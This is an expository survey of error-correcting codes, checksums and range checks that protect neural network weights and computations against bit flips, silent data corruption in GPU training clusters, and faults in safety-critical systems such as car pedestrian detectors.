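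By a rough calculation, 8-bit weights have room for a code of this kind. If the check bits replace the lowest bit of each weight, eight weights provide eight spare positions, and SECDED needs only seven to protect the remaining 56 data bits. No weight changes by more than one step out of 255. Like Guan and colleagues' scheme, this adds no memory overhead, but it slightly reduces the precision of every weight, whereas theirs limits the weight's size. Lu and colleagues object that codes embedded during training correct only a fixed number of errors because the codewords are short, and say that their own real-number code can correct more errors as the network grows.

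### Protecting only the bits that matter

SECDED stops working at much higher error rates. If 1% of all bits flip, about 16% of its 72-bit words contain at least two flips. Huang and colleagues therefore use a BCH code, a relative of Hamming's that can correct up to 115 flips in an 8,191-bit word. At the 1% rate, a word that long contains about 82 flips on average. Each word holds 6,722 data bits, so protecting every bit would add 21.9% to the memory.

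To reduce this overhead, Huang and colleagues protect only some of the 32 bits in each weight. The protected positions can differ between layers but are the same for all weights in a layer, because a separate list for every weight would take up too much space. They search for good positions with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In each round, the program picks the bits for one layer after another, adds random errors to the unprotected bits and measures the network's accuracy. The reward is higher when accuracy is close to its original value and the overhead is close to a chosen target. The method doesn't change the weights, so the network needs no retraining.

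The simplest scheme protects the same number of leading bits in every layer. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 1% of bits flipping, its accuracy drops sharply once the overhead falls below 4.5%. Learning which bits to protect works down to 3.9%, which means protecting about 18% of the bits. A code that reaches Shannon's theoretical limit would increase the saving from 14.3% to 25.7%.

In several layers, the program left the second and third exponent bits unprotected and protected later ones. It did so because nearly all flips in those two positions go from 1 to 0 and shrink the weight to almost nothing. The second exponent bit is 1 in every weight with an absolute value between 2⁻⁶³ and 2, and the third is 1 in every weight between 2⁻³¹ and 2. The fifth exponent bit is 0 in many weights below 2⁻⁷, or 0.0078, and a flip there makes them 256 times as large. Huang and colleagues confirmed in separate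 tests that flips from 0 to 1 did most of the damage. For 8-bit integers, where the leading bits are the most important, the freer search had no clear advantage over protecting the first few bits.

### Output codes against damaged weights

Output codes are meant to preserve the network's predicted label without repairing the damaged weights. They can be used without knowing how the memory works, so they can also help with analogue chips, which store each weight as an electrical conductance and suffer from gradual drift as well as flips.

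The obstacle is again that the output bits share early layers, so their errors tend to occur together. Yu, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *COLA*, combine three measures against this:

- They give every output bit its own last layers, much as Verma and Swami did.
- In the shared layers, they train the weight lists of different neurons to be perpendicular to one another, so that independent errors in the inputs do not become correlated errors in the outputs.
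- They add a penalty to the training objective for total correlation, which is the sum of the entropies of the individual output errors minus their joint entropy. It is zero if the errors are independent.

A theorem motivates the penalty. If the total correlation is below ε, the probability of a wrong label is at most

P₀ + √(1 − e^(−ε)),

where P₀ is the probability that the output errors add up to more than half the code's minimum distance, calculated as if the errors were independent. A better code can reduce P₀ but not the second term, which is large even for weak correlation. For ε = 0.01 it is already 10 percentage points, and for ε = 0.1 it is 31. Yu and colleagues take this as the explanation for why longer codes help so little. However, the formula is only an upper bound, and the actual error rate could be far below it.

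They tested a 127-bit Hadamard code on CIFAR-100, with random flips in 8-bit weights. All the networks had between 33 and 34.2 million weights, and the results are averages over 100 simulations:

| Bits flipped | One-hot, softmax | Output code | Output code, separate last layers | COLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.1% | 48.0% | 68.6% | 71.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.0% | 46.2% | 68.1% | 70.6% |
| 1% | 9.7% | 31.6% | 60.3% | 63.2% |
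| 5% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 5.0% | 41.5% |

The code alone made the network perform much worse when the weights had no errors. Separate last layers fixed this and gave most of the protection at 1%, but protection at 5% required the full method.

Another of their experiments suggests that the code itself contributes little. They multiplied every weight in a CIFAR-10 network by a random factor, typically between 0.6 and 1.65, to imitate an analogue chip. Accuracy was 36.1% for the ordinary network and 68.6% for COLA, which combined a 63-bit code with measures to make errors less correlated. A one-hot network with softmax reached 66.7% with the same measures. Code length made little difference without them, as codes of 10, 15 and 63 bits gave 50.4%, 49.9% and 52.0% accuracy. With them, the figures were 63.0%, 66.2% and 68.6%.

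### A guarantee for very wide networks

*Error Correction Output Codes for Robust Neural Networks against Weight-errors* (Yu, Jing and colleagues, 2024) proves a condition under which damaged weights leave the decoded label unchanged. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of networks with extremely wide hidden layers. Training moves the weights of such a network only slightly from their random starting values, which makes its behaviour predictable.

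The theorem applies to fully connected networks and becomes exact as the layers and the code grow without limit. It assumes bounded inputs, an activation function such as ReLU, whose change in output is at most proportional to the change in its input, and two technical conditions on the kernel and on the start of training. Each weight receives an independent Gaussian error, and σ is the typical size of these errors relative to the initial weights.

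Write the codewords in +1s and −1s, and divide all Euclidean distances by √N, where N is the number of bits. Let D be the distance from the chosen codeword to its nearest neighbour, U the distance from the fault-free output to the chosen codeword, and Ξ a bound on how far the weight errors can move the output. The label stays the same, with a probability that approaches 1, if

D/2 > U + Ξ.

If two codewords of length N differ in d bits, then D/2 = √(d/N). This is 0.71 for a Hadamard code of any length. For a one-hot code it is 0.45 with ten classes and 0.14 with 100, so one-hot labels should become more fragile as the number of classes grows. Repeating a one-hot code lengthens it without changing d/N, so it does not relax the condition.

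The formula for Ξ grows with depth. As printed, it cannot be used for ReLU because it would require dividing by zero, but the steps of the proof give approximately

Ξ ≈ σ · L(L + 3)/2

for L layers and small errors. With three layers and a perfect output, the Hadamard code's guarantee covers weight errors of up to about 8% of the initial weight size. With 16 layers it covers only about 0.5%. Like the parity code's guarantee, it does not correct the network's original mistakes.

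Three of the four networks in the experiments were convolutional, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. These are the results for VGG-16, a 16-layer network, on CIFAR-100, where ω is the standard deviation of the noise added to each weight:

| Code | Bits | No noise | ω = 0.008 | ω = 0.012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 100 | 62.8% | 3.7% | 1.1% |
| Repeated one-hot | 2,100 | 66.5% | 39.6% | 8.5% |
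| Random | 2,048 | 68.0% | 64.8% | 58.5% |
| Hadamard | 2,048 | 67.9% | 65.3% | 60.7% |
| Hadamard with some opposites | 2,048 | 68.4% | 65.8% | 61.4% |

The last code, designed by Yu and colleagues, gives some classes the opposite of another class's codeword, so that these pairs differ in every bit. It was only slightly better than a plain Hadamard code, which was only slightly better than random codewords. The ratio d/N predicted the large difference between these codes and one-hot labels. But length helped too. Repeating the one-hot code raised accuracy from 3.7% to 39.6% at ω = 0.008.

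These results fit poorly with the earlier ones. In the COLA experiments on CIFAR-10, a 15-bit Hadamard code was no better than a one-hot code unless further measures reduced the correlation. In the 2024 experiments on the same dataset, a 16-bit Hadamard code kept 45.7% accuracy at ω = 0.03, while a one-hot code kept 11.2%. The two studies used different noise, so the value of a longer code may depend on the type of damage. Neither the theorem nor the 2024 experiments cover bit flips, which change a few weights by a large amount instead of all weights by a little.

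### Flips that an attacker chooses

All these tests placed the errors at random. A random flip in a 32-bit weight has a 1 in 32 chance of hitting the dangerous first exponent bit, but an attacker who can choose the position will hit it every time. Huang and colleagues mention earlier studies that searched for specific error patterns and found some that seriously damaged networks.

An attacker can flip bits in memory without having permission to write to it. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain rows of memory cells so often that the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows, which may belong to another user. GPUHammer, a 2025 paper from the University of Toronto, showed that this also works on the memory of an NVIDIA graphics card. A single well-placed flip ruined an image classifier. NVIDIA advised switching on error-correcting memory.

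SECDED corrects a single flip, wherever the attacker puts it. It detects two flips in the same word, and the machine can then halt or reload the weights, which prevents a wrong answer but lets the attacker interrupt the service. Three flips give the word the wrong overall parity, just as one flip does, so the memory handles them as a single error. In roughly half of all cases, the failed checks point to a valid position, and the memory flips a fourth bit without raising an alarm. To corrupt a weight without being detected, an attacker therefore needs several flips in one word before the memory next checks it, which is much harder than causing one flip somewhere.

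The lower-overhead schemes give an attacker more options. Weight nulling misses two flips in the same weight, so an attacker can defeat it by flipping a harmless bit in that weight along with a dangerous one. Selective protection leaves most bits uncovered, including exponent bits whose flips can delete weights one at a time. The in-place code has the same limits as SECDED. None of these codes helps against an attacker who can write to the memory normally, because the memory will calculate check bits that match the false weights.

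A hardware fault can also corrupt many neighbouring bits at once, and a code that corrects one flip per word is then of little use. *Structural Coding* (Asgari, Geissler and colleagues, 2023) presents a separate scheme for such faults, because existing protection either added too much overhead or did not cover them.

Large language models have far more bits that can flip. Many store their weights in bfloat16, which keeps the first 16 bits of the 32-bit format, including all eight exponent bits. A model with 8 billion weights in this format has 128 billion bits, of which 8 billion are first exponent bits. If one bit in a billion flips at random, the model has about 128 flips, and about eight of them hit a first exponent bit. SECDED would almost certainly repair them all, because the chance that even one word in the model contains two flips is about 1 in 200,000. At one flip in a million bits,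 about five words would contain two flips, which the memory would detect but could not correct.

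## Checking and correcting the computation itself

A memory code protects a number only after the processor has stored it. If a faulty multiplier outputs 58 instead of 50, the memory calculates check bits for 58 and stores a valid codeword.

Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong result that raises no alarm. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective graphics processors (GPUs) from clusters where ByteDance trains language models. They found no correlation between the GPUs' wrong results and the number of errors their memory codes had detected. A code can catch such faults only if correct arithmetic on encoded inputs produces an encoded result.

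### Row and column sums

*Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations* (Huang and Abraham, 1984) showed that matrix multiplication, the main operation in a neural network, preserves simple sums. When a layer processes several images at once, it multiplies a table of weights A by a table of inputs B, which has one column per image. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

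Huang and Abraham add a row to A that contains its column sums, 4 and 6, and a column to B that contains its row sums, 11 and 15. Multiplying the extended tables gives:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 |
| Column check | 62 | 72 | 134 |

The four numbers in the top left are the ordinary product AB. The processor obtains 41 as 1 × 11 + 2 × 15, without using 19 or 22, yet 19 + 22 is also 41. This always works because, if **1** is a column of ones,

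(AB)**1** = A(B**1**).

Now suppose the processor outputs 58 instead of 50. Row 2 adds up to 101 instead of 93, and column 2 to 80 instead of 72. The wrong entry is where row 2 and column 2 cross. Both sums are 8 too high, so subtracting 8 from that entry corrects it.

If one entry of a valid table changes, its row check, its column check and the corner must also change for the table to stay valid. Any two valid tables therefore differ in at least four entries, so the code has distance 4. It can correct one wrong entry, or detect up to three if the program doesn't try to correct any. Four errors can go undetected if they form a rectangle and cancel in every row and column.

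One faulty processor could cause such a pattern if it calculates many entries. Huang and Abraham prove that guaranteed detection of a single faulty processor requires dividing an n × n checksum table among at least n²/(2n − 1) processors, or about n/2.

The extra work is small for large matrices. With one processor per entry, an n × n product needs 2n + 1 additional processors, which is about 2% more for n = 100, compared with 100% more for calculating everything twice.

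For a layer that processes a single image, B has only one column and its row sums are a copy of that column, so extending B would mean doing the whole calculation twice. The extra row in A still detects an error with little extra computation, but cannot locate it. *ATTNChecker* (2024) describes the usual solution, a second check row that multiplies the entries by 1, 2, 3 and so on before adding them. In the example, the plain sum of column 2 is 8 too high. The weighted sum is 1 × 22 + 2 × 58 = 138 instead of 122, which is 16 too high. Since 16/8 = 2, the error is in row 2.

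More elaborate checksums can correct more errors. *Grid-like Error-Correcting Codes for Matrix Multiplication with Better Correcting Capability* (2025) presents one such method and proves an upper limit on what it can correct.

### Rounding

Computers round their results, so two ways of calculating the same sum can give slightly different answers. Huang and Abraham therefore allow a small tolerance. A large rounding error may still cause a false alarm, but they consider this better in many cases than an inaccurate result. *Tests and Tolerances for High-Performance Software-Implemented Fault Detection*, by Turmon, Granat and colleagues, applies checksum tests to common matrix and Fourier routines.

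The tolerance hides small faults, especially at low precision. The bfloat16 format has eight significant binary digits, so between 512 and 1,024 it can represent only multiples of 4. If a row has 256 entries of this size, rounding typically shifts its sum by about 18, so a fault that changes one entry by 10 would be hard to notice.

In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem on ByteDance's GPUs, which multiply bfloat16 numbers but add up the products in a 32-bit format and round only the final result. Lei and colleagues calculate the checksum from the unrounded values. When they injected errors as large as the median difference between the two checksums in fault-free training, the 32-bit checksum detected 98% of them and the bfloat16 checksum detected none. The bfloat16 checksum reached a similar detection rate only when the errors were about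 10,000 times as large.

An injected error of that size is no larger than ordinary rounding error, so a checksum alone is not enough to distinguish them. The system, called AEGIS, therefore repeats a suspicious calculation later and reports a fault only if the result differs. It does most of this work while the GPU would otherwise be waiting for data.

*ATTNChecker* points out that earlier checksum methods were not designed for errors that make an entry infinite or undefined. If the 50 in the example becomes infinite, the discrepancy does too, and subtracting it from the entry gives no usable number. The program has to rebuild the entry from the row's checksum and other entries, as 93 − 43.

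### Activations and attention

Checksums work for matrix multiplication because it is linear, but activation functions are not linear. The values 3 and −3 add up to 0, but after ReLU they become 3 and 0, which add up to 3. A program therefore has to check the checksums before the activation and calculate new ones afterwards. These checksums do not detect a fault in the activation itself.

Transformers, the networks behind language models, have another nonlinear step, softmax, in the middle of an operation called attention. For each word, the network compares a list of numbers called a query with another list, called a key, from each word it can draw on. Softmax turns the scores from these comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and the network uses the weights to average a third set of lists, the values.

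*FT-Transformer* (2025) protects the matrix products in attention with checksums and restricts the nonlinear results to permitted ranges. A range check adds little overhead but misses any wrong value inside the range. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) instead treats attention as a product of two matrices, the softmax weights and the values. It compares the total of all the outputs with a predicted total that the hardware calculates alongside the attention.

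Lei and colleagues found a check for training that also covers the softmax. Training works backwards through the network to calculate gradients, which show how the error responds to each number. If P is the table of softmax weights, dO the gradient for the attention output and dV the gradient for the values, then

dV = PᵀdO.

Every row of the attention matrix P sums to 1, so each column of the value gradient dV must have the same total as the matching column of the output gradient dO. A softmax fault that makes a row sum to something else will usually break this equality. But if a query or key is wrong before attention begins, softmax still produces weights that sum to 1, and the check passes. A separate checksum has to cover the matrix products that produce the queries and keys.

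### Checksums inside the weights

Lu and colleagues build the checksum into the layer instead of adding a row to it. They choose a list of numbers a and adjust the weights H so that aᵀH = 0. If every entry of a is 1, this means that each column of weights adds up to zero, so the last row is minus the sum of the others. Without faults, the output y = Hx then satisfies

aᵀy = (aᵀH)x = 0

for every input x. To check the layer, a program adds up its outputs before the activation. A total other than zero, allowing for rounding, means that a weight or a sum is wrong.

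A wrong weight attached to a black pixel, whose value is 0, passes the check but has no effect on that image. Errors that cancel each other also pass. Lu and colleagues argue that exact cancellation has probability zero under very general conditions, but a check that allows for rounding also passes errors that cancel only approximately.

Repairing the weights takes more equations. Lu and colleagues choose fixed tables of numbers Bⱼ and adjust the weights H so that multiplying each weight by the matching entry of Bⱼ and adding the products gives zero, written ⟨Bⱼ, H⟩ = 0. If errors E change the stored weights to H + E, the same calculation gives ⟨Bⱼ, E⟩, so each table provides one equation about the errors.

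There are far fewer equations than weights, so many error patterns fit them. The program picks the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. This favours patterns in which most entries are zero. Suppose two weights may be wrong and the only equation is E₁ + 2E₂ = 6. The pattern (6, 0) has norm 6, (2, 2) has norm 4 and (0, 3) has norm 3, so the program picks (0, 3). If the true pattern was (6, 0), the program needs more equations to rule out (0, 3). Lu and colleagues rely on a 2005 result by Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao, who showed that this kind of minimisation can recover the errors exactly if they are few enough and the equations are suitable.

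They tested the method on two layers:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected layer | First, 256 × 784 | Last, 10 × 512 |
| Weights solved for together | 3,584 (one of 56 groups) | 5,120 |
| Equations | 514 | 1,012 |
| Wrong weights with accuracy nearly unchanged | Up to 210 | Up to 210 |

The CIFAR-10 network was 93.18% accurate before Lu and colleagues added constraints or errors. The 210 wrong weights are 4.1% of its last layer, but only 0.1% of the MNIST layer.

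The MNIST figure of 210 wrong weights may be too low. Lu and colleagues put between 5 and 30 errors in each group and give the total as 70 to 420, which fits 14 groups, not 56. If all 56 groups had 15 errors each, the network tolerated 840 wrong weights.

The method adds no weights, but the equations reduce the number of weights that training can set freely by 14% in the MNIST layer and 20% in the CIFAR-10 layer. The program also needs the tables Bⱼ. Even if all the MNIST groups share the same 500 tables of 3,584 numbers each, the tables contain about nine times as many numbers as the layer they protect. Lu and colleagues suggest reusing the tables across layers, and a program could also regenerate random tables from a short seed.

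### Why the zero-sum constraint is harmless

Lu and colleagues find it "quite surprising" that the ten rows of the CIFAR-10 output layer can add up to zero without reducing accuracy. The following derivation, which is not in their paper, explains why. Let m be the average of the ten rows, and subtract it from each of them. The rows then add up to zero. For any input x, each logit yₖ falls by the same amount, c = m · x, and softmax gives

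e^(yₖ − c) / Σᵢ e^(yᵢ − c) = e^(yₖ) / Σᵢ e^(yᵢ),

because the factor e^(−c) cancels. The logits 5, 2 and −1, for instance, become 3, 0 and −3, and all the probabilities stay the same. The same applies to the biases.

Lu and colleagues impose their constraints by orthogonal projection, which makes the smallest possible change to the weights. For the zero-sum constraint alone, this means subtracting the average row from every row. That shifts all the logits equally, so only the 500 other constraints could have changed the network's decisions. Replacing the last row with minus the sum of the others would also satisfy the zero-sum constraint, but it would change the last class's logit relative to the rest. In a hidden layer, even subtracting the average can affect the result, because it can push a ReLU neuron's sum below zero.

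### What the experiments leave untested

The method is also meant to correct computation faults, but the experiments are weak evidence that it does. The errors that Lu and colleagues added to the layer's outputs had a standard deviation of only 0.01. In the CIFAR-10 network, these outputs are the logits. Shifting a logit by 0.01 changes the ratio of two classes' probabilities by about 1%, which almost never changes the prediction. Accuracy would have stayed nearly the same if these errors had been left uncorrected.

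The correction step also assumes reliable arithmetic. After recovering E, the algorithm calculates the computation error as e = y − (H + E)x, and outputs y − Ex − e. Substituting the first formula into the second gives

y − Ex − y + (H + E)x = Hx.

The faulty output y cancels, so the algorithm just recalculates the layer with the repaired weights. If the second calculation has an error, so does the corrected output. Lu and colleagues also propose solving for E and e together, but that version requires y = (H + E)x + e, so it determines e by the same recalculation.

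A layer could correct its outputs without recalculating them if it had more constraints of the form aᵀH = 0. Correcting t wrong outputs takes at least 2t constraints. Both experiments used one constraint, which can detect an error but not locate it.

The evidence that the method repairs weights is better, but errors with a standard deviation of 2 would stand out among trained weights. Setting unusually large weights to zero, as in weight nulling, might therefore have worked almost as well. Lu and colleagues compared their network only with and without correction, so they did not test this.

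### Multiplying inside the memory

Some chips multiply inside the memory to avoid moving weights to a processor. They can do this with a crossbar, a grid of wires that stores each weight as an electrical conductance where two wires cross. When the inputs are applied as voltages to one set of wires, the current through each crossing is the voltage times the conductance, and the currents add up along each wire in the other set. The chip doesn't read out individual weights, so an ordinary memory code can't correct them before the multiplication.

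In 2018, Ben Feinberg and colleagues proposed arithmetic codes for these chips. The designer multiplies every stored number by a fixed integer, such as 19. If the weights are 3 and 5 and the inputs are 2 and 1, the right answer is 11. The chip stores 57 and 95 and calculates 57 × 2 + 95 × 1 = 209, which is 19 × 11. If an error raises the result to 217, dividing by 19 leaves a remainder of 8. The 18 possible errors that add or subtract one power of two from 1 to 256 all leave different remainders, so among them a remainder of 8 identifies an error of +8. The code misses any error that is a multiple of 19, and each stored number needs four or five more bits.

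Arithmetic codes require whole numbers, but a crossbar's output is a continuous current with a little noise in every entry. Ron Roth's analogue codes tolerate this noise and treat only outliers, such as those a short circuit causes, as errors. A single checksum can reliably detect only large outliers. Suppose that n outputs, including the check value, should add up to zero and that noise can shift each by up to δ. Noise alone can then shift the sum by nδ, so the alarm threshold must be at least that high. Noise can also cancel up to nδ of an outlier, so detection is certain only if the outlier exceeds 2nδ, which is 512δ for 256 outputs.

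How well such a code handles errors therefore depends on the size of the differences between codewords as well as the number of positions in which they differ. If two codewords differ by a large amount in one position and only slightly in the others, one outlier and some noise can turn one codeword into the other. A good code avoids this by keeping the largest difference small relative to the next largest. *On the Height Profile of Analog Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) studies ratios of this kind, and *A New Class of Geometric Analog Error Correction Codes* (2026) presents new codes for crossbars.

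Mathematicians have also begun to establish the limits of these codes. *Tight Lower Bounds on The Single-Error Detection Threshold for Analog Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) resolves two open problems about detecting a single outlier. *Optimal Exponent of the Single-Error Correction Threshold with Fixed Redundancy* (2026) gives the first asymptotic lower bound on how large an outlier must be before a code can correct it.

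Other methods reduce the noise itself. *Harnessing the Full Potential of RRAMs through Scalable and Distributed In-Memory Computing* (2025) describes a program that writes the weights, measures how far they are from their targets, and rewrites them until the error is small enough or it runs out of attempts. It then combines three products. If the chip stores A + E instead of A and receives x + d instead of x, then

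A(x + d) + (A + E)x − (A + E)(x + d) = Ax − Ed.

If both errors are about 1%, the remaining error is about 0.01%. However, the first product uses the exact matrix A, so the method needs an accurate way to multiply by it.

### Wrong results in training clusters

Silent data corruption is rare on any one GPU but common in large clusters. Zheng and colleagues cite a Meta report that training on 16,000 GPUs had a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours, and that roughly 1.4% of these failures were silent corruption, which works out to one case every eight days. They also cite Google's figure of one case every one to two weeks. In 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, Lei and colleagues found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or about one every eight days in a cluster of 10,000. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, such as an undefined loss (the measure of error that training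 tries to reduce). These rates count only detected cases, so the true rates may be higher.

Zheng and colleagues explain why such hardware faults are hard to diagnose. In one case, engineers started ten training runs from the same saved state. At least six had sudden jumps in the loss at different steps, while others ran normally. In another case, a GPU miscalculated a remainder, and the program later crashed at a line of code that was correct. Engineers can spend weeks looking for a software bug before they suspect the hardware.

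The faults can appear at any point in a GPU's life. Tests before deployment found only a quarter of the cases, and about 40% appeared after around a year of use. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the calculations that had exposed the faults, some GPUs failed every time and others once in 100 million attempts. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, partly because many faults depend on the exact numbers and operations involved.

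ByteDance therefore checks the training calculations themselves. Training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. Besides using checksums, AEGIS combines all the numbers in each version with bitwise XOR to make a fingerprint, then compares the two fingerprints. Each fingerprint holds one parity bit for each bit position, so it misses two flips in the same position.

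This comparison found 12 of the 18 incidents. Checksums and statistical warnings based on them found the other six, though AEGIS calculated checksums for only a sample of operations. In tests without sampling, the whole system slowed training by an average of 1.6% with row checks and 2.4% with row and column checks. Sampling reduced the slowdown to 0.86% in production. Lei and colleagues know of one faulty GPU that AEGIS missed, because the fault was in a part of the network it did not monitor.

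In a separate test, AEGIS caught the faults on all eight machines, while the manufacturer's diagnostic program caught them on two. The choice of machines favoured AEGIS, because all eight had passed offline tests before they produced errors in training. One had a single flipped bit in its memory that the memory's error-correcting code had missed. Zheng and colleagues, also at ByteDance, rule out memory as the source of the errors in the cases they studied.

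In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into small language models during training. Errors in queries and keys hardly changed the loss at first but caused some of the greatest lasting damage. *TrainSDC* therefore calculates queries and keys twice and compares fingerprints of the two results. For other parts of the network, it checks for unusual jumps in the size of the values and repeats the training step if it finds one.

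They also multiply all gradients by 2¹⁵ during the backward calculation and divide by it afterwards. This makes more of the leading exponent bits 1, and flipping a 1 to 0 shrinks the number. For a gradient of 2⁻²⁰, the exponent bits are 01101011, and flipping the fourth multiplies the gradient by 65,536. After scaling, the bits are 01111010, and the same flip divides it by 65,536. The first bit is still 0, so flipping it, which is the most dangerous error, still enlarges the number.

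The table gives the results for a model with the Llama 3.2-1B design. Xia and colleagues injected faults 813 times during each run, flipping four bits in each affected value. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a smaller increase is better. The update check comes from *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026). Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao look for harmful changes to the weights and repeat the latest step when they find one.

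| Protection | Slowdown | Increase in perplexity, 10 values per fault | Increase in perplexity, 100,000 values per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.04 | Training failed |
| *ATTNChecker* | 7.65% | 4.07 | 25.4 |
| Update check | 12.1% | 2.49 | 1.25 |
| *TrainSDC* | 1.65% | 0.00 | 0.17 |

On a second model, Qwen3-0.6B, *TrainSDC* slowed training by 6.76% and *ATTNChecker* by 36.7%. The comparison puts *ATTNChecker* at a disadvantage because it protects only attention, and Xia and colleagues injected faults throughout the network.

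*TrainSDC* also misses most small faults. Its check for unusual jumps raised no false alarms in 200 healthy steps on either model, but it caught 35% of the tested faults on the Llama model and 15% on the Qwen model when ten values were wrong, compared with 85% and 67% when 100,000 were wrong. Gradient scaling provided most of the protection against small faults.

Xia and colleagues also assume that a fault will not recur when the GPU repeats a calculation. At ByteDance, every incident that Lei and colleagues found came from a lasting defect. Most such defects cause errors only occasionally, so repeating a calculation on the same GPU usually exposes them. But a GPU that produces the same error every time will pass this test, and only a checksum or a comparison with another GPU can reveal the error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) likewise attributes most cases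 in large-scale training to latent defects, which cause errors only under certain conditions or after enough wear.

*Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* compares training on defective and healthy hardware and reports that the effect of the faults correlates strongly with how stable the training is.

Checksums for matrix products can check only part of a network's computation. Of the 23 GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied, the first detected error was in an ordinary matrix multiplication on four and in attention on three. On six others, it was in normalisation, averaging or moving values between positions, where a matrix checksum does not apply.

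## Costs and use in safety-critical systems

A car that brakes for pedestrians has to process each camera image before the next one arrives, on a chip with a limited price and power supply. Unlike a training cluster, it can't stop to repeat a suspicious calculation. An error-correcting code for such a system therefore has to be effective while adding little to processing time, power use and chip cost.

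### What the codes cost

The table gives one configuration of each code, with costs from the original experiments or from the code's construction. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Code | Errors covered | Assurance | Added bits or parameters | Added time or energy | Accuracy without errors | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit output code in four networks (Verma and Swami) | Wrong output bits, whatever the cause | Measured; accuracy below 5% under an adaptive attack | 3.4 times as many parameters | — | 89.1%, against 86.4% for one ordinary network | Yes |
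| Parity bit for each layer (Raviv and colleagues) | One missing input per neuron | Proof, for ±1 inputs and weights | One weight per neuron, plus parity gates | — | Unchanged | No, if the network already uses ±1 |
| SECDED memory | One flipped bit per 64-bit word; detects two | Proof | 12.5% more memory | — | Unchanged | No |
| Check bits inside the weights (Guan and colleagues) | Same as SECDED | Proof | None | No extra time, by their account | 57.1%, against 57.0% (SqueezeNet) | Yes |
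| BCH code on selected bits (Huang and colleagues) | Up to 115 flips per 8,191-bit word | Proof for the protected bits; measured for the network | 3.9% more memory | — | Unchanged | No |
| Equations on the weights (Lu and colleagues) | A few wrong weights; some wrong sums | Measured | No parameters, but tables of constraints | — | Nearly unchanged | No |
| Checksums and fingerprints during training (Lei and colleagues) | Wrong results in the monitored operations | Measured | Check values for each monitored operation | 0.86% slower | Unchanged | No |

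Some of the overheads are percentages of memory bits, some are percentages of parameters, and the last is a percentage of time on a training cluster. Storing 12.5% more bits may not slow down a chip that has separate wires for the check bits, but it can slow down one that fetches them over the same wires as the weights. None of the figures measures energy use, which matters in a battery-powered device.

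The overhead of even a single method depends on what researchers measure. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) describes Ranger, a program that adds range checks to a network. The checks increased the number of arithmetic operations by an average of 0.53%, but they increased the average running time on GPUs by 2.4%, from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds. The increase in operations was smaller for VGG16 (0.10%) than for SqueezeNet (1.58%) because VGG16 does far more arithmetic for each value that Ranger checks.

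ByteDance's 0.86% figure depended partly on idle GPU time, which a chip in a car may not have. A fair ranking would require testing every method on the same chip, with the same network, number format and fault rate.

### Copies, repeats and range checks

Engineers can also protect a network without a code by using duplicate hardware. If two chips process the same image and their answers differ, there is a fault, but the comparison can't show which answer is right. With three chips, a voter can take the majority answer. Majority voting covers any fault that affects only one chip, including faults in activation functions and control circuits, which matrix checksums miss. Chen and colleagues consider such hardware too expensive for many products, because the copies also need synchronisation and voting.

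A cheaper option is to run the same chip twice, but this takes more time. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that a self-driving car has 33 milliseconds to classify each image. YOLOv5, an object detector from 2020, needed 25.5 milliseconds, which leaves time for about 29% more computation. Running it twice would take 51 milliseconds.

That rules out duplicating every calculation on that chip, but the chip can still repeat a calculation after an alarm. At 50 km/h a car travels about 46 centimetres in 33 milliseconds, so a result that arrives one image late on rare occasions may be acceptable. Repetition does not help if a stored weight is wrong or a broken circuit makes the same mistake every time.

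Range checks don't need extra chips or a second run. To set up Ranger, one such check, an engineer runs about a fifth of the training images through the network and records the largest value in each activation layer. From then on, the program reduces any larger value to that maximum. This doesn't restore the correct value, but most networks tolerate small errors. In one example, a fault changed a predicted steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°. With the range check, the prediction was 156.91°.

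Chen and colleagues flipped random bits in the results of individual operations and counted how often the network's answer became wrong:

| Networks | Without range checks | With range checks |
|---|---|---|
| Six image classifiers | 14.92% | 0.44% |
| Comma.ai steering model | 24.98% | 0.49% |
| Nvidia Dave steering model | 20.42% | 7.35% |

They attribute the weaker result for Dave to its last step, an arctangent, which can turn a small error into a large change in angle. Without faults, accuracy stayed the same or rose very slightly in all eight networks.

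The tests used only ten images per network, all of which the network had already classified correctly, and left out faults in the last layer, where range checks don't work. Chen and colleagues suggest duplicating that layer, which is very small. They assume that error-correcting codes or parity bits already protect the memory, so range checks complement a memory code rather than replace it.

Range checks miss errors that stay within the permitted range. If a layer's limit is 1,000, the check misses a fault that changes a 3 to 900. A lower limit catches more faults but also alters correct values. Chen and colleagues lowered the limits for a retrained version of the steering model Dave so that they covered 99.9% of the sampled values instead of all of them. The average steering error rose from 2.65° to 2.88°, which they call a marginal loss. But the root mean square error, which gives more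 weight to the large mistakes that matter most in steering, rose by 41%.

### A pedestrian detector

Suppose a car has a program that brakes when a neural network detects a pedestrian ahead in a camera image. SECDED protects the memory, checksums protect the matrix products, and range checks limit the activations.

If a stray neutron flips the first exponent bit of a stored weight, SECDED corrects the flip when the processor next reads the word, so the network never receives the wrong value. Without SECDED, range checks would limit the damage but leave the weight uncorrected. Majority voting among three chips could also mask the error, but only if each chip had its own memory.

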